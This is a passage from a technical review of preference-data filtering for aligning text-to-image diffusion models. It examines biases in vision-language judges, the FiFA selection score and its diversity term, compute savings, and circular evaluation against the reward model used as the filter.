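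PickScore reached 58.6 per cent, well below its 70.5 per cent on Pick-a-Pic. Hu and colleagues suggest that older reward models do worse on images from newer generators because they were trained on images from older generators. A strong vision-language model is therefore the better choice for labelling new images. The better choice for filtering Pick-a-Pic v2 is less clear, because PickScore was trained on that kind of image.

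### Biases of vision-language judges

The order of the images can change which one a language model picks. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, had Qwen3-VL-4B choose the best of three or four images for each of 300 prompts about everyday life in ten countries, and repeated each choice with the images in three different orders. The model picked the first image 48.8 per cent of the time, against 27.8 per cent expected by chance, and its choice changed with the order on 59.7 per cent of prompts. Picking the image with the highest CLIP score gave better results than the model did. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B showed almost no preference for the first image and beat CLIP, although its choice still changed on 43.0 per cent of prompts.

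Gemini 2.0 Flash has a milder form of the problem. *EditReward* (2025) reports that Gemini's accuracy was 55.28 per cent when the preferred image was always on the left and 50.16 per cent when it was always on the right.

Asking about one quality at a time may make position bias worse. *TASTE* (2026) reports position-bias rates for six vision-language judges comparing AI-generated graphic designs. The rates ranged from 37 to 91 per cent for colour harmony and from 28 to 79 per cent for overall aesthetic preference, and every judge had a lower rate on the overall question. These models are attractive mainly because they can be asked specific questions, so the result is a concern for datasets like ViPO, although graphic designs may not be typical of other images.

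The damage that position bias does to a preference dataset depends on how the developer orders the images. Suppose position decides the verdict in a fifth of pairs and the judge is right about all the others. If the order is random, half of the verdicts decided by position are wrong, so 10 per cent of all labels are flipped and training needs about 1.6 times as many pairs to compensate. If one generator's images always come first, these errors all favour the same generator, and adding more pairs doesn't help. Many ViPO pairs set a Seedream-3.0 image against one from another generator, and the description of the labelling doesn't mention swapping the order.

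Adding a second judge doesn't reliably correct for position bias. Seo compared Qwen3-VL-4B with SmolVLM2, a smaller model that also favours early positions, and found that the two often agreed because of an image's position rather than its quality. On the 59 prompts where they agreed, people rated the chosen images 0.060 points lower than a random pick, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Checking the same judge against itself, by showing it the images in different orders, worked better. On the 121 prompts where Qwen3-VL-4B chose the same image in all three orders, its choices were 0.141 points better than random, while on the rest they were slightly worse than random. But with Qwen3-VL-8B, the choices that failed this check were still 0.068 points better than random, so dropping them would mostly discard good decisions. Seo concludes that developers need to test such a filter again whenever they change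 the judge. If there are only two images and the judge picks a different one in each order, the result is a tie, and the developer has to drop the pair, ask another judge or use a human label if there is one.

Swapping the order doesn't remove biases that come from the images themselves. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) altered images to trick judges into overrating how well they matched the prompt. Every judge they tested gave inflated scores, and neither comparing images in pairs nor changing the judge's instructions to counter the bias eliminated it.

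Judges may also favour models related to them. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examines this for image captions, where a judge may prefer its own text because it assigns that wording a higher probability. This explanation doesn't carry over directly to pictures from a separate image generator, but the bias is still worth checking for in ViPO's human-quality category. There, Seed-VL-1.5 alone decides between a Seedream-3.0 image and its rival, and ByteDance developed both Seed-VL-1.5 and Seedream-3.0.

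Li and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset may contain the judges' biases and call a large-scale comparison with human labels a critical next step. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* instead corrects for a biased judge during training, using a smaller set of human labels.

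## Prompt diversity and the combined selection score

A filter that selects only for wide preference margins and well-written prompts could choose 5,000 pairs about dragons, and a model trained on them would learn little about street scenes or still lifes. FiFA therefore also measures prompt diversity and combines it with the preference margin and the prompt score in a single number.

### How wide margins cluster

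Yang and colleagues measured the variety of the prompts by word entropy, which is high when a set of prompts uses many words about equally often and low when a few words make up most of the text. It was 8.05 for all of Pick-a-Pic v2 but only 7.18 for the pairs with wide margins. Because entropy is logarithmic, this drop is equivalent to cutting the vocabulary roughly in half, from about 3,100 equally common words to 1,300 if the logarithms are natural, or from 265 to 145 if they are base 2.

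Some of this drop would occur in any small subset, because a few thousand prompts can't contain as many different words as the full set of 58,960 prompts. A random subset of the same size would be a better baseline than the full dataset.

The other two measures conflict. Singular entropy, which measures how evenly the prompts' embeddings spread across different directions, fell from 7.47 to 7.03. Semantic diversity, which is based on the average cosine similarity between embeddings, rose from 0.56 to 0.63, and Yang and colleagues treat higher values as more diverse. These results would both make sense if the wide-margin prompts form tight clusters that are far apart. Two prompts picked at random would then usually be very different, even though most prompts had near-copies.

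The way Kirstain and colleagues collected Pick-a-Pic probably makes such clusters more likely. Since the winner of each round stays on the screen, one outstanding image can beat a series of weak ones and produce a run of wide-margin pairs with the same prompt. If the user then changes a word and carries on, the next run has almost the same prompt.

### Measuring diversity from nearest neighbours

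FiFA measures prompt diversity as the entropy of the selected prompts' embeddings. A text encoder turns each prompt into a vector c, and the entropy is

H(C) = −E[ log p(c) ]

where p(c) is the density of prompts around c and E is the average over the selected prompts. When prompts crowd into a few regions, most of them lie where the density is high, so the entropy is low.

Nobody knows the density p, but the distances between prompts give an estimate. Take N prompts in a space of m dimensions, and let ρ be the distance from one prompt to its k-th nearest neighbour. A ball of radius ρ around that prompt contains k of the other N − 1 prompts. Its volume is V·ρᵐ, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1, so the density is roughly

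p ≈ k / ( (N − 1) · V · ρᵐ )

Taking minus the logarithm and averaging over all the prompts gives

H ≈ log(N − 1) − log k + log V + m · (average of log ρ)

Apart from a small correction, this is the Kozachenko-Leonenko estimator, which *A New Estimator of Kullback–Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (2026) reviews. For a fixed number of prompts, only the last term depends on where they lie. FiFA therefore keeps just the average log distance and multiplies it by an adjustable weight.

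*Entropy Estimation via Uniformization* (2023) explains that the estimator assumes constant density inside each ball. This assumption is doubtful for text embeddings, which usually have hundreds of dimensions, because even the nearest neighbour can be far away. The entropy estimate may be poor as a result, but FiFA only needs to identify which prompts have close neighbours, and it can do that directly from the distances.

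Because the score uses the logarithm of the distance, halving a distance always lowers the score by the same amount, whether it goes from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.1 to 0.05. The logarithm also keeps the ranking the same when all the embeddings are multiplied by a constant, because this adds the same number to every score.

The distances have to be between distinct prompts, because identical prompts have a distance of zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. All pairs from one prompt then get the same diversity value, so this value can't prevent pairs from a single prompt from filling the selection.

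FiFA handles repeated prompts with a separate limit of five pairs per prompt. If this leaves fewer pairs than the developer wants, the limit doubles. For example, 600 prompts with at least ten pairs each can supply 3,000 pairs under a limit of five and 6,000 under a limit of ten, so a target of 5,000 requires one doubling. The 5,000 pairs that FiFA selects from Pick-a-Pic v2 cover about 2,000 prompts, an average of 2.5 pairs per prompt, compared with 14 in the full dataset. For HPDv2, the average drops from about six to fewer than two.

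All of this measures variety only in the prompt text. Two unrelated prompts can both produce a sharp winner and a blurry loser, and the model would then learn much the same thing from both pairs. According to the G-optimal design argument, pairs should vary in how the winner differs from the loser, and prompt diversity measures that only indirectly.

### The combined score

The full selection works as follows.

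1. Calculate each pair's preference margin with the proxy reward model.
2. Look up the language model's score for its prompt.
3. Embed all the prompts in the dataset and find the distance from each one to its k-th nearest neighbour.
4. Add the three terms: score = margin + α · prompt score + γ · log(distance).
5. Sort the pairs from the highest score to the lowest.
6. Keep the top K pairs, with no more than five from any prompt. If there aren't enough, double the limit.

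The weights α and γ set the importance of prompt quality and diversity, and Yang and colleagues use 0.5 for both. Their pseudocode covers the scoring and sorting but leaves out the limit per prompt, which they describe separately. They don't specify k or the text encoder. Computing the distances between all prompts in Pick-a-Pic v2 takes about 1.7 billion simple calculations, a small job for a GPU.

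Here is the score for three invented pairs, with margins in PickScore points and natural logarithms.

| Pair | Margin | Prompt score | Distance | 0.5 × prompt score | 0.5 × log distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3 | 0.80 | 1.5 | −0.11 | 3.39 |
| B | 0.5 | 8 | 0.80 | 4.0 | −0.11 | 4.39 |
| C | 1.5 | 8 | 0.05 | 4.0 | −1.50 | 4.00 |

Pair B ranks first even though PickScore gives its better image only a 62 per cent chance of being preferred, which is close to a tie. Pair A has the clearest preference, at 88 per cent, but ranks last because its prompt is as plain as "A man with a hat". Pair C has a fairly wide margin and a good prompt, but it loses 1.39 points relative to B because another prompt in the dataset is nearly identical.

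At these weights, one extra point of prompt score makes up for half a point of margin, and the full range from 0 to 10 changes the combined score by five points. Halving the distance lowers the combined score by 0.35 points. The prompt score can therefore easily outweigh the margin, although Yang and colleagues describe the margin as the key component.

### The scale of the margin

The balance also depends on the units. Yang and colleagues' histogram for Pick-a-Pic v2 plots PickScore without multiplying it by 100, so the margins run from 0 to 0.1. On that scale, pair A's margin would be 0.02. No margin could add more than about 0.1 to the total, while the prompt score could add up to 5, so FiFA would select pairs mostly by their prompts. Neither the formula nor the pseudocode rescales the terms.

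The published prompt scores suggest that the margins were on a larger scale. With α = 0.1 and no diversity term, the selected pairs had a mean prompt score of 6.55, below the full dataset's 6.81. If margins had gone no higher than 0.1, one point of prompt score would have counted as much as the widest margin, and nearly all the selected prompts would have had top ratings.

Yang and colleagues most likely calculated the margins in points, as in the worked example. The sample code for PickScore on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, already scales up the raw similarity by the model's learned constant. Anyone reusing FiFA should still check the units in the paper's source code, because a difference of 100 times in the margins would make it a different method.

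With margins in points, B's first place is less worrying because FiFA keeps only about 0.6 per cent of Pick-a-Pic v2, so a pair has to do well on several terms. Even with a perfect prompt score, a pair with B's margin and distance would score only 5.39. A pair with the same distance, a margin of 4 and an average prompt score of 6 would score 6.89. As long as at least 5,000 eligible pairs score above 5.39, FiFA leaves out near-ties like B. But a developer who wanted to keep half the dataset would be choosing among many pairs like A and B, and the prompt score would decide many of those choices.

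The same weights can also have a different effect with another proxy reward model, because its margins may be larger or smaller on average. Dividing each term by its standard deviation before adding them would make the weights easier to reuse. Yang and colleagues report that setting both weights to 0.5 also works well on HPDv2, where the margins come from HPSv2.

The choice of α matters more when wide margins and good prompts rarely occur together. In Pick-a-Pic v2, selecting by margin alone lowered the mean prompt score. But in preference data for language models, Djuhera and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between prompt quality and reward margin. They argue that a clearer prompt leaves less doubt about which response is better, which widens the margin. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the correlation describes the whole dataset, while Yang and colleagues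 looked only at pairs with wide margins. Even if better prompts usually have wider margins, offensive or very simple prompts could still be common among the widest. If the correlation in language-model data also holds among the widest margins, a separate prompt score may be less necessary for filtering that data.

### What the shortcut loses

Yang and colleagues aim to find the set of K pairs that maximises the total margin and prompt score plus γ times the entropy of the set's prompts. Finding the best set isn't feasible, because there are far too many possible sets to search and the entropy depends on which prompts are chosen together. FiFA instead approximates this objective by scoring each pair separately.

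The shortcut gives diversity much more weight than the original objective does. The original objective has one entropy term for the whole set alongside the sum of thousands of margins, so entropy would hardly affect the result at γ = 0.5. The score has a distance term for every pair. This isn't a problem, because Yang and colleagues tuned γ for the score, but the original objective would need a different value of γ.

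Measuring distances over the whole dataset instead of the selected pairs causes a more serious loss. If two prompts are nearly identical to each other but far from all the others, both get a low diversity value and FiFA may drop both, even though dropping one would remove the duplication. A greedy method could keep one, because it picks one pair at a time and measures distances only to the prompts it has already picked.

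Suppose two places are left and pairs B and C from the worked example are still available. Pair D has a margin of 1.4 and a prompt score of 8, and its prompt is the near-copy of C's. Pair E has a margin of 1.3 and a prompt score of 6. Each of these pairs' prompts is 0.8 from the closest one already picked, and the prompts of B and E are also 0.8 from C's.

| Pair | FiFA's score | Greedy score, first pick | Greedy score, second pick |
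|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| C | 4.00 | 5.39 | already picked |
| D | 3.90 | 5.29 | 3.90 |
| E | 4.19 | 4.19 | 4.19 |

FiFA keeps B and E, which leaves out the subject that C and D share. The greedy method picks C first, which lowers D's score from 5.29 to 3.90, and then picks B. It therefore keeps C instead of E, even though E has a wider margin and a better prompt.

This example assumes k = 1, so a single near-copy lowers the score. With k = 5, a prompt would need five close neighbours before its diversity value fell as much, and FiFA would be more likely to keep both C and D than to drop both.

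The shortcut can overstate, but never understate, how redundant a prompt will be in the final selection, because removing other prompts can only lengthen the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour or leave it unchanged. FiFA therefore tends to reject some prompts that would have been distinctive once their neighbours were removed.

A greedy version would also take little computation. Each pick requires one new distance for every prompt in the dataset, so 5,000 picks from Pick-a-Pic v2 take about 295 million distance calculations, fewer than FiFA's comparison of all prompts with one another. The greedy version might not find the best possible set, but it would avoid the loss in the example. Yang and colleagues didn't include one among their baselines.

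Both methods can select too many pairs from a large cluster of similar prompts. For example, if a dataset contains 300 wordings of the same portrait request, each 0.2 from its nearest neighbour, FiFA lowers each pair's score by about 0.8 points, however many similar pairs it has already kept. Most of these pairs can still be selected if their margins are two points wider than those of other pairs. The limit of five doesn't prevent this, because each wording counts as a separate prompt. A greedy method based on the nearest neighbour has the same weakness after its first pick from the cluster. Limiting the number of pairs per cluster would address this more directly.

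Coreset selection instead aims to find a small subset with the same statistical properties as the full dataset. It would probably keep one of C and D to represent both. But it would also give common subjects more weight than rare ones, whereas FiFA's distance term favours prompts unlike the rest. Some prompts are unusual only because they are garbled, so the distance term works best when combined with a prompt score.

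Yang and colleagues applied Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec's 2020 coreset method to CLIP embeddings. It performed poorly and took longer to filter the data than FiFA. They explain that it wasn't designed for aligning diffusion models. A more specific reason may be that most pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 have small margins, so the representative subset a coreset method selects would too. The result is further evidence for selecting wide margins, but it doesn't show whether FiFA would benefit from handling near-copies differently.

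### Which parts of the score matter

Yang and colleagues tested the three components separately by tuning SD1.5 on subsets selected by one criterion at a time and comparing PickScore on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts.

| Selection rule | Effect on PickScore |
|---|---|
| Narrow margins alone | Worst result of all |
| Prompt score alone | No particular effect |
| Prompt diversity alone | No particular effect |
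| Wide margins alone | Large improvement |
| All three components | Best result, slightly ahead of wide margins alone |

Most of the gain comes from the margin. Yang and colleagues added the other two components at the same time, so it is unclear from their comparison how much of the slight extra gain is due to diversity. In a separate experiment with a modified loss, FiFA's lead over selecting by wide margins alone grew as training went on. That would make sense if repeated training on a narrow set of prompts does increasing harm.

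This comparison probably favours the margin, because PickScore both supplied the margins and measured the results. An average score on Pick-a-Pic prompts is also a weak test of diversity, because diversity is mainly meant to help with prompts unlike those in the training data.

The diversity term changes which prompts FiFA selects. The next table gives Yang and colleagues' figures for different values of γ, with the prompt score switched off.

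| Selection | Word entropy | Semantic diversity | Singular entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 8.05 | 0.56 | 7.47 |
| Wide margins alone | 7.18 | 0.63 | 7.03 |
| γ = 0.1 | 7.37 | 0.65 | 7.18 |
| γ = 0.5 | 7.46 | 0.68 | 7.30 |
| γ = 1.0 | 7.56 | 0.74 | 7.48 |

At FiFA's usual setting of γ = 0.5, the selection recovers about a third of the lost word entropy and three-fifths of the lost singular entropy. Doubling γ to 1 fully restores singular entropy, but word entropy stays well below that of the full dataset, perhaps partly because the subset is so much smaller.

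The exact weights have little effect on the tuned model, and Yang and colleagues call FiFA robust to both in their slides. They found that α works well between 0.1 and 1.0 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5, with the best result at 0.5 for both. Very high weights selected pairs with too little margin, and very low ones selected poor or repetitive prompts. Performance still stayed high compared with training on the full dataset, because every combination used the margin. Yang and colleagues compared the settings by PickScore on the same Pick-a-Pic test prompts as their main results, so some of the best combination's small lead may be due to chance.

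To show that diversity helps with unfamiliar requests, Yang and colleagues compared two models' images of raccoons in different artistic styles. One model was trained on pairs selected by margin and prompt score, and the other on pairs selected by margin, prompt score and diversity. The second model was better at styles such as "Vincent van Gogh" and "abstract cubism". These examples suggest that diversity helps, but they cover only one animal and a few styles. Ratings of many images across a broad set of prompts, from models trained with and without the diversity term, would be much more convincing.

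A pilot experiment gives clearer support for the diversity term. Yang and colleagues built a deliberately repetitive dataset from Pick-a-Pic prompts that occurred more than 20 times or shared common keywords, then ran FiFA on it with different values of γ. Performance fell without the diversity term because the model trained mostly on similar prompts, but when the term was included, training on the selected subset worked about as well as training on the full set.

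Diversity thus seems to matter much more when the original data is repetitive. The limit of five pairs per prompt already restricts exact duplicates, so the diversity term probably helped mainly with prompts that were similar but not identical. FiFA only matched training on the full set here, whereas it did better than full-set training on the ordinary Pick-a-Pic v2 data.

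## How much preference data can be discarded

Yang and colleagues' main experiment suggests that a developer can discard more than 99 per cent of Pick-a-Pic v2. They used FiFA to pick 5,000 of its 851,293 pairs, tuned SD1.5 and SDXL on them with Diffusion-DPO, and compared the results with models tuned on the full dataset. They say in the abstract that they used less than 0.5 per cent of the data, although 5,000 pairs is nearer 0.6 per cent. They repeated the experiment on HPDv2, where 5,000 pairs is 0.8 per cent of the data.

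### FiFA against the full dataset

Yang and colleagues generated images for 446 Pick-a-Pic test prompts, 1,630 PartiPrompts and the 3,200 prompts of the HPSv2 benchmark. The table shows how much each model trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 gained over its untuned version. PickScore and HPSv2 scores are multiplied by 100, as usual.

| Model and test prompts | PickScore, full data | PickScore, FiFA | HPSv2, full data | HPSv2, FiFA | Aesthetic, full data | Aesthetic, FiFA |
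|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, Pick-a-Pic | +0.37 | +0.82 | +0.11 | +0.69 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| SD1.5, PartiPrompts | +0.25 | +0.63 | +0.22 | +0.83 | +0.05 | +0.18 |
| SD1.5, HPSv2 benchmark | +0.44 | +1.05 | +0.33 | +1.08 | +0.15 | +0.30 |
| SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | +0.50 | +0.53 | +0.47 | +0.57 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| SDXL, PartiPrompts | +0.40 | +0.41 | +0.43 | +0.54 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| SDXL, HPSv2 benchmark | +0.39 | +0.46 | +0.46 | +0.55 | 0.00 | +0.02 |

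The difference is large for SD1.5. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, its PickScore rose from 20.82 to 21.19 with the full dataset and to 21.64 with FiFA. The result also held when Yang and colleagues used the best, worst or median of the four images they generated for each prompt, so a few lucky images don't explain it.

For SDXL, the two models score almost the same, and some of the gaps may be too small to be meaningful. Yang and colleagues list the untuned SDXL twice, once for each training dataset, and its PickScore differs by 0.02 to 0.05 between the two entries on the same prompts. FiFA's lead over the full dataset is only 0.01 to 0.07.

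Random seeds alone probably don't cause differences that big. In *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) generated images from a Diffusion-DPO version of SDXL with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.004 for PickScore and 0.008 for HPSv2. Something else, perhaps a sampling setting, must have changed between the two entries for the untuned model. These standard deviations don't include variation between training runs, which could easily be larger. The safest reading is that FiFA's SDXL model is about as good as the full-data one on these scores.

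That would still be impressive, because FiFA uses much less computation. On NVIDIA A6000 cards, the FiFA run for SDXL took 18.3 GPU-hours, including the time to score the data, against an estimated 1,760.4 for the full dataset. Yang and colleagues got that estimate by timing 20 updates and scaling the result up to 1,000. For SD1.5, the FiFA run took 13.6 GPU-hours, against 56.2 for the full dataset.

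### What people preferred

FiFA's advantage is clearer in the human evaluation than in the scores. Yang and colleagues used 100 prompts from each of the four HPSv2 categories to compare two SDXL models, one trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 filtered with FiFA and the other on the full dataset. For each prompt, three of the 24 raters saw one image from each model, in random left-right order. For overall quality, they preferred the FiFA model 54.8 per cent of the time and the full-data model 37.0 per cent, with the rest presumably ties. The abstract gives this 17.8-point gap as 17 per cent. The FiFA model also led by 17 points on visual appeal and by 15 on match to the prompt.

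This sample is large enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the gap. The margin of error on the gap is about 5 points if all 1,200 judgements are independent. It would be about 9 points if the three people judging each prompt always agreed, since there would then be only 400 independent judgements.

The size of the gap is harder to explain. On these prompts the FiFA model leads by 0.07 points of PickScore, which corresponds to a win rate of about 52 per cent under the Bradley-Terry model. People chose it 60 per cent of the time, excluding ties, so they evidently saw something that PickScore doesn't capture or underweights. Better training prompts might have made the model more faithful to details, but no human test compares FiFA with selection by margin alone, so this is untested.

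### Where the saving comes from

A smaller dataset doesn't reduce the compute needed for each update, so the saving has to come from somewhere else. Wallace, Dang and colleagues trained the original Diffusion-DPO models with batches of 2,048 pairs in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*. Yang and colleagues used the released SDXL checkpoint from that work as their full-data model, and trained their own full-data SD1.5 model with the same batch size.

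| Setting | SDXL, FiFA | SDXL, full data | SD1.5, FiFA | SD1.5, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Not stated |
| Pairs per update | 128 | 2,048 | 128 | 2,048 |
| Pairs processed, counting repeats | 12,800 | 2,048,000 | 128,000 | Not stated |
| Average uses of each pair | 2.6 | 2.4 | 26 | Not stated |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | about 0.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 10 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |

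(The full-data learning rate for SDXL comes from Wallace and colleagues' formula, with β at 5,000.)

The FiFA run for SDXL processed 1/160 as many pairs as the larger run, with a tenth as many updates and batches a sixteenth of the size. The larger run took 1,760.4 GPU-hours for 2,048,000 pairs, or about 3.1 GPU-seconds per pair. At that rate, any 12,800 pairs, filtered or not, would take about 11 GPU-hours. The FiFA run took 18.3 GPU-hours, and scoring the dataset probably accounts for much of the difference.

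The filter adds a few hours, and the time saved comes from stopping training early. Testing whether the filter makes it possible to stop early without losing much quality would require training SDXL on 12,800 unfiltered pairs with the same settings and comparing the result with the model trained on filtered pairs. Without that run, we can't rule out that the standard recipe for SDXL is simply much longer than it needs to be.

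### Differences in the training settings

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is a bigger concern for SD1.5. The FiFA run started at ten times the full-data rate, then dropped to a quarter of that starting rate after 200 updates and to a tenth of it after 400.

Yang and colleagues trained SD1.5 with Adam, an optimiser that typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate per update, however large the gradient is. Adding up the learning rates over a run therefore gives a rough limit on how far the weights can move. The sum is 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ for FiFA and would be 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ for the full dataset after 2,000 updates, the length of one of Wallace and colleagues' SD1.5 runs. The filtered model's weights could move nearly twice as far, which may explain some of its lead.

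This explanation doesn't fit the SDXL results. By the same rough measure, the FiFA run could move the weights less than a third as far as the full-data run, yet it reached similar scores.

The full-data SD1.5 run was also surprisingly short. Yang and colleagues' run took 56.2 GPU-hours on A6000s, while the LPO team estimated that standard Diffusion-DPO training of SD1.5 takes 240 GPU-hours on A100s, which are faster. Yang and colleagues may have stopped well short of the standard length, but if so, the model doesn't seem to be much worse for it. Its PickScore rose by 0.44 points on the HPSv2 benchmark prompts, close to the 0.45 that Liu and colleagues measured for Diffusion-DPO on the same benchmark. The full-data baseline thus looks like a normal Diffusion-DPO model, although a higher learning rate might have improved it.

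Yang and colleagues kept the original settings for the large dataset, which is reasonable for a baseline, but chose new ones for the small dataset. A fairer comparison would tune the learning rate and batch size for both.

Training loss reportedly fell quickly with FiFA, whereas with the full dataset it barely converged and eventually rose at some points. This is weaker evidence that the model learned more than it looks, because the filter chose pairs that are easy to tell apart. A model will have a lower loss on easy pairs even if it has learned nothing more.

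### When the filter is also the judge

PickScore was used both to select the pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2 and to measure the outcome, so a gain in PickScore alone would prove little. The other scores are more informative, and for SD1.5 they support FiFA. Averaged over the three sets of prompts, HPSv2 rose by 0.87 with FiFA and by 0.22 with the full dataset. The aesthetic gain was also more than twice as large with FiFA. HPSv2 shares some of PickScore's biases because both build on CLIP, but shared biases alone are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

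The results on HPDv2, where HPSv2 selected the pairs, are less reassuring. The table gives average gains over the three sets of prompts.

| Model and training data | HPSv2 (the filter) | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, full HPDv2 | +0.35 | +0.14 | −0.01 |
| SD1.5, FiFA | +0.97 | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| SDXL, full HPDv2 | +0.16 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| SDXL, FiFA | +0.45 | −0.03 | +0.16 |

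Compared with training on the full dataset, FiFA almost tripled the gain in HPSv2 for both models but did slightly worse on PickScore. SDXL's PickScore ended up just below that of its untuned version on all three sets of prompts (e.g. 22.24 against 22.28 on the Pick-a-Pic prompts). A drop of 0.04 is small enough to ignore. It matters more that a gain of nearly half a point in HPSv2 brought no improvement in PickScore.

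The aesthetic score, which was not used in the selection, did rise. The tuned SDXL probably makes prettier images in a style that raises HPSv2 scores but has little effect on PickScore. The human evaluation covered only the models trained on Pick-a-Pic, so it is unknown whether people would prefer these images.

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* has the same overlap, since it uses PickScore both to select pairs and as one of its evaluation metrics. It acknowledges the possible circularity, and defends the filter as a way to remove very ambiguous pairs so that a small set of human labels gives a cleaner starting point. That is a good reason to filter, but PickScore is still not a neutral measure of the result.

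### Random pairs, and the peak at 5,000

The comparison with random selection avoids the problem of unequal settings, provided that Yang and colleagues trained all their small subsets in the same way. FiFA beat random pairs when they tuned SD1.5, and it also beat the coreset method, selection by DPO loss and selection of high-scoring winners. They conclude that a small dataset isn't enough for efficient training and that the choice of pairs matters.

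They measured these results with PickScore, which favours a filter based on PickScore. Their separate comparison with random pairs has the same weakness, because ImageReward was used both to select the filtered pairs and to score the results. The comparison with the full dataset includes independent scores and human judgements, but its settings were unequal. The comparison with random pairs used equal settings but lacks those independent measures. Training on 5,000 random pairs with FiFA's settings and having people judge the results would settle most of this. The closest existing test is Jang and colleagues' experiment with 18 per cent subsets, where conflict-free pairs beat random ones even on scores that the filter hadn't used. That supports careful selection, but with about 30 times as many pairs.

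Yang and colleagues also varied K, the number of pairs that FiFA keeps. PickScore rose with K up to 5,000 and fell beyond that. They suggest that smaller sets lack variety, so the model overfits to a few prompts and images, and that larger sets include pairs with narrow margins or poor prompts. They add that the best size may depend on the dataset, and that more pairs may help if the original data is good.

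How much data can be discarded probably also depends on the length of training. If every subset got 1,000 updates of 128 pairs, as in the main experiment, then each run processed 128,000 pairs, counting repeats. With K at 5,000, the model trains on each pair about 26 times. With K at 50,000, it trains on each pair two or three times, and the average pair is worse. As long as the model isn't overfitting, a short run does best with only the highest-quality pairs.

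A longer run could use more pairs. By the earlier arithmetic for wrong labels, if training uses every pair equally often, adding a pair makes the overall direction clearer when its net push is more than half the current average. If the selected pairs have a PickScore gap of 4, their net push is 0.96, so adding pairs with a net push above 0.48 would still help. That requires a gap of just over 1 point. Pick-a-Pic v2 almost certainly has far more than 5,000 such pairs, since PickScore could hardly predict 70 per cent of choices if nearly all the gaps were narrower.

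The peak at 5,000 is therefore best understood as the right size for a run with little compute. Singh and colleagues got better results from 5.33 per cent of Pick-a-Pic than from the full dataset, and Semi-DPO's first stage did the same with about a fifth of it. Nobody has compared these sizes using the same filter and tuning the training length for each, so the best size for a developer with plenty of computing time is unknown.

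### Small datasets without a margin filter

Wallace and colleagues had a less encouraging result with a subset they chose for another reason. They tuned the Dreamlike model on the pairs in which both images came from Dreamlike, about 15 per cent of the dataset. The model improved only a little, and they suggest that the small amount of data may be why.

The subset's size now seems a doubtful explanation, since 15 per cent is about 128,000 pairs, over 25 times as many as FiFA uses. A likelier reason is that two images from one model tend to be similar in quality. Wu and colleagues found that annotators agree less when the models behind the images are closely matched, so a Dreamlike-only subset probably has a higher proportion of near-ties than the full dataset. If so, the result shows that a model can learn little from even a large subset when the images in each pair are close in quality.

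Kim and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size separately from noise in human labels. Their method, DDSPO, can work without human labels. They took prompts from DiffusionDB, deleted 40 to 70 per cent of the words in each, and generated one image from the full prompt and one from the shortened prompt. They treated the image from the full prompt as the winner. They then tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 10,000, 100,000 or 200,000 pairs, using either Diffusion-DPO or their own loss. At each denoising step, their loss pulls the model towards the untuned model's prediction from the full prompt and away from its prediction from the shortened one.

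With 10,000 pairs, DDSPO improved substantially on the untuned model's GenEval score of 0.4245, and it beat Diffusion-DPO at every dataset size. With 200,000 pairs, DDSPO scored 0.5045 and Diffusion-DPO 0.4841. At Kim and colleagues' default of 100 updates with 2,048 pairs each, a run processes 204,800 pairs, which is about one pass through the largest dataset and 20 through the smallest. When the labels are reliable, training repeatedly on a twentieth of the data can evidently still improve the model substantially.

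The choice of loss also matters. Kim and colleagues compared Diffusion-DPO and DDSPO on a toy problem that used points on a plane instead of images, with 12, 120 or 1,200 pairs per category. With 12, Diffusion-DPO often blurred the categories together, while DDSPO kept them apart. More pairs helped both methods. Diffusion-DPO may therefore be one of the losses less suited to a tiny dataset, though we can't infer from a toy problem how many pairs it would need for images.

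### Five hundred images

Diffusion-DRO, the method in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, discards the most data. It ranks the images in Pick-a-Pic v2 by HPSv2 score and keeps the top 500 as examples of good work, about 0.05 per cent of the 1,029,802 combinations of text and image. It replaces human-labelled losers with images that the model generates during training, and updates the model to favour the examples over those images.

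The researchers tuned SD1.5 this way and compared it with the released Diffusion-DPO model, which was trained on the full dataset. They left HPSv2 out of the evaluation because they had used it to filter the data. The figures are Diffusion-DRO's win rates.

| Opponent | PickScore | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, Pick-a-Pic prompts | 78.4 | 83.2 | 41.4 | 84.2 |
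| Diffusion-DPO, HPDv2 prompts | 79.8 | 80.0 | 39.1 | 82.3 |
| Diffusion-DPO after fine-tuning on the 500 images, Pick-a-Pic prompts | 64.0 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 56.2 |

Diffusion-DRO won by a wide margin on three of the four scores. The last row shows that much of this advantage came from the 500 images. When the researchers fine-tuned SD1.5 on those images in the ordinary way before applying Diffusion-DPO, Diffusion-DRO's win rate fell from 83.2 to 55.0 per cent on the aesthetic score and from 84.2 to 56.2 per cent on ImageReward. In a user study, people preferred Diffusion-DRO to this stronger model 56.67 per cent of the time.

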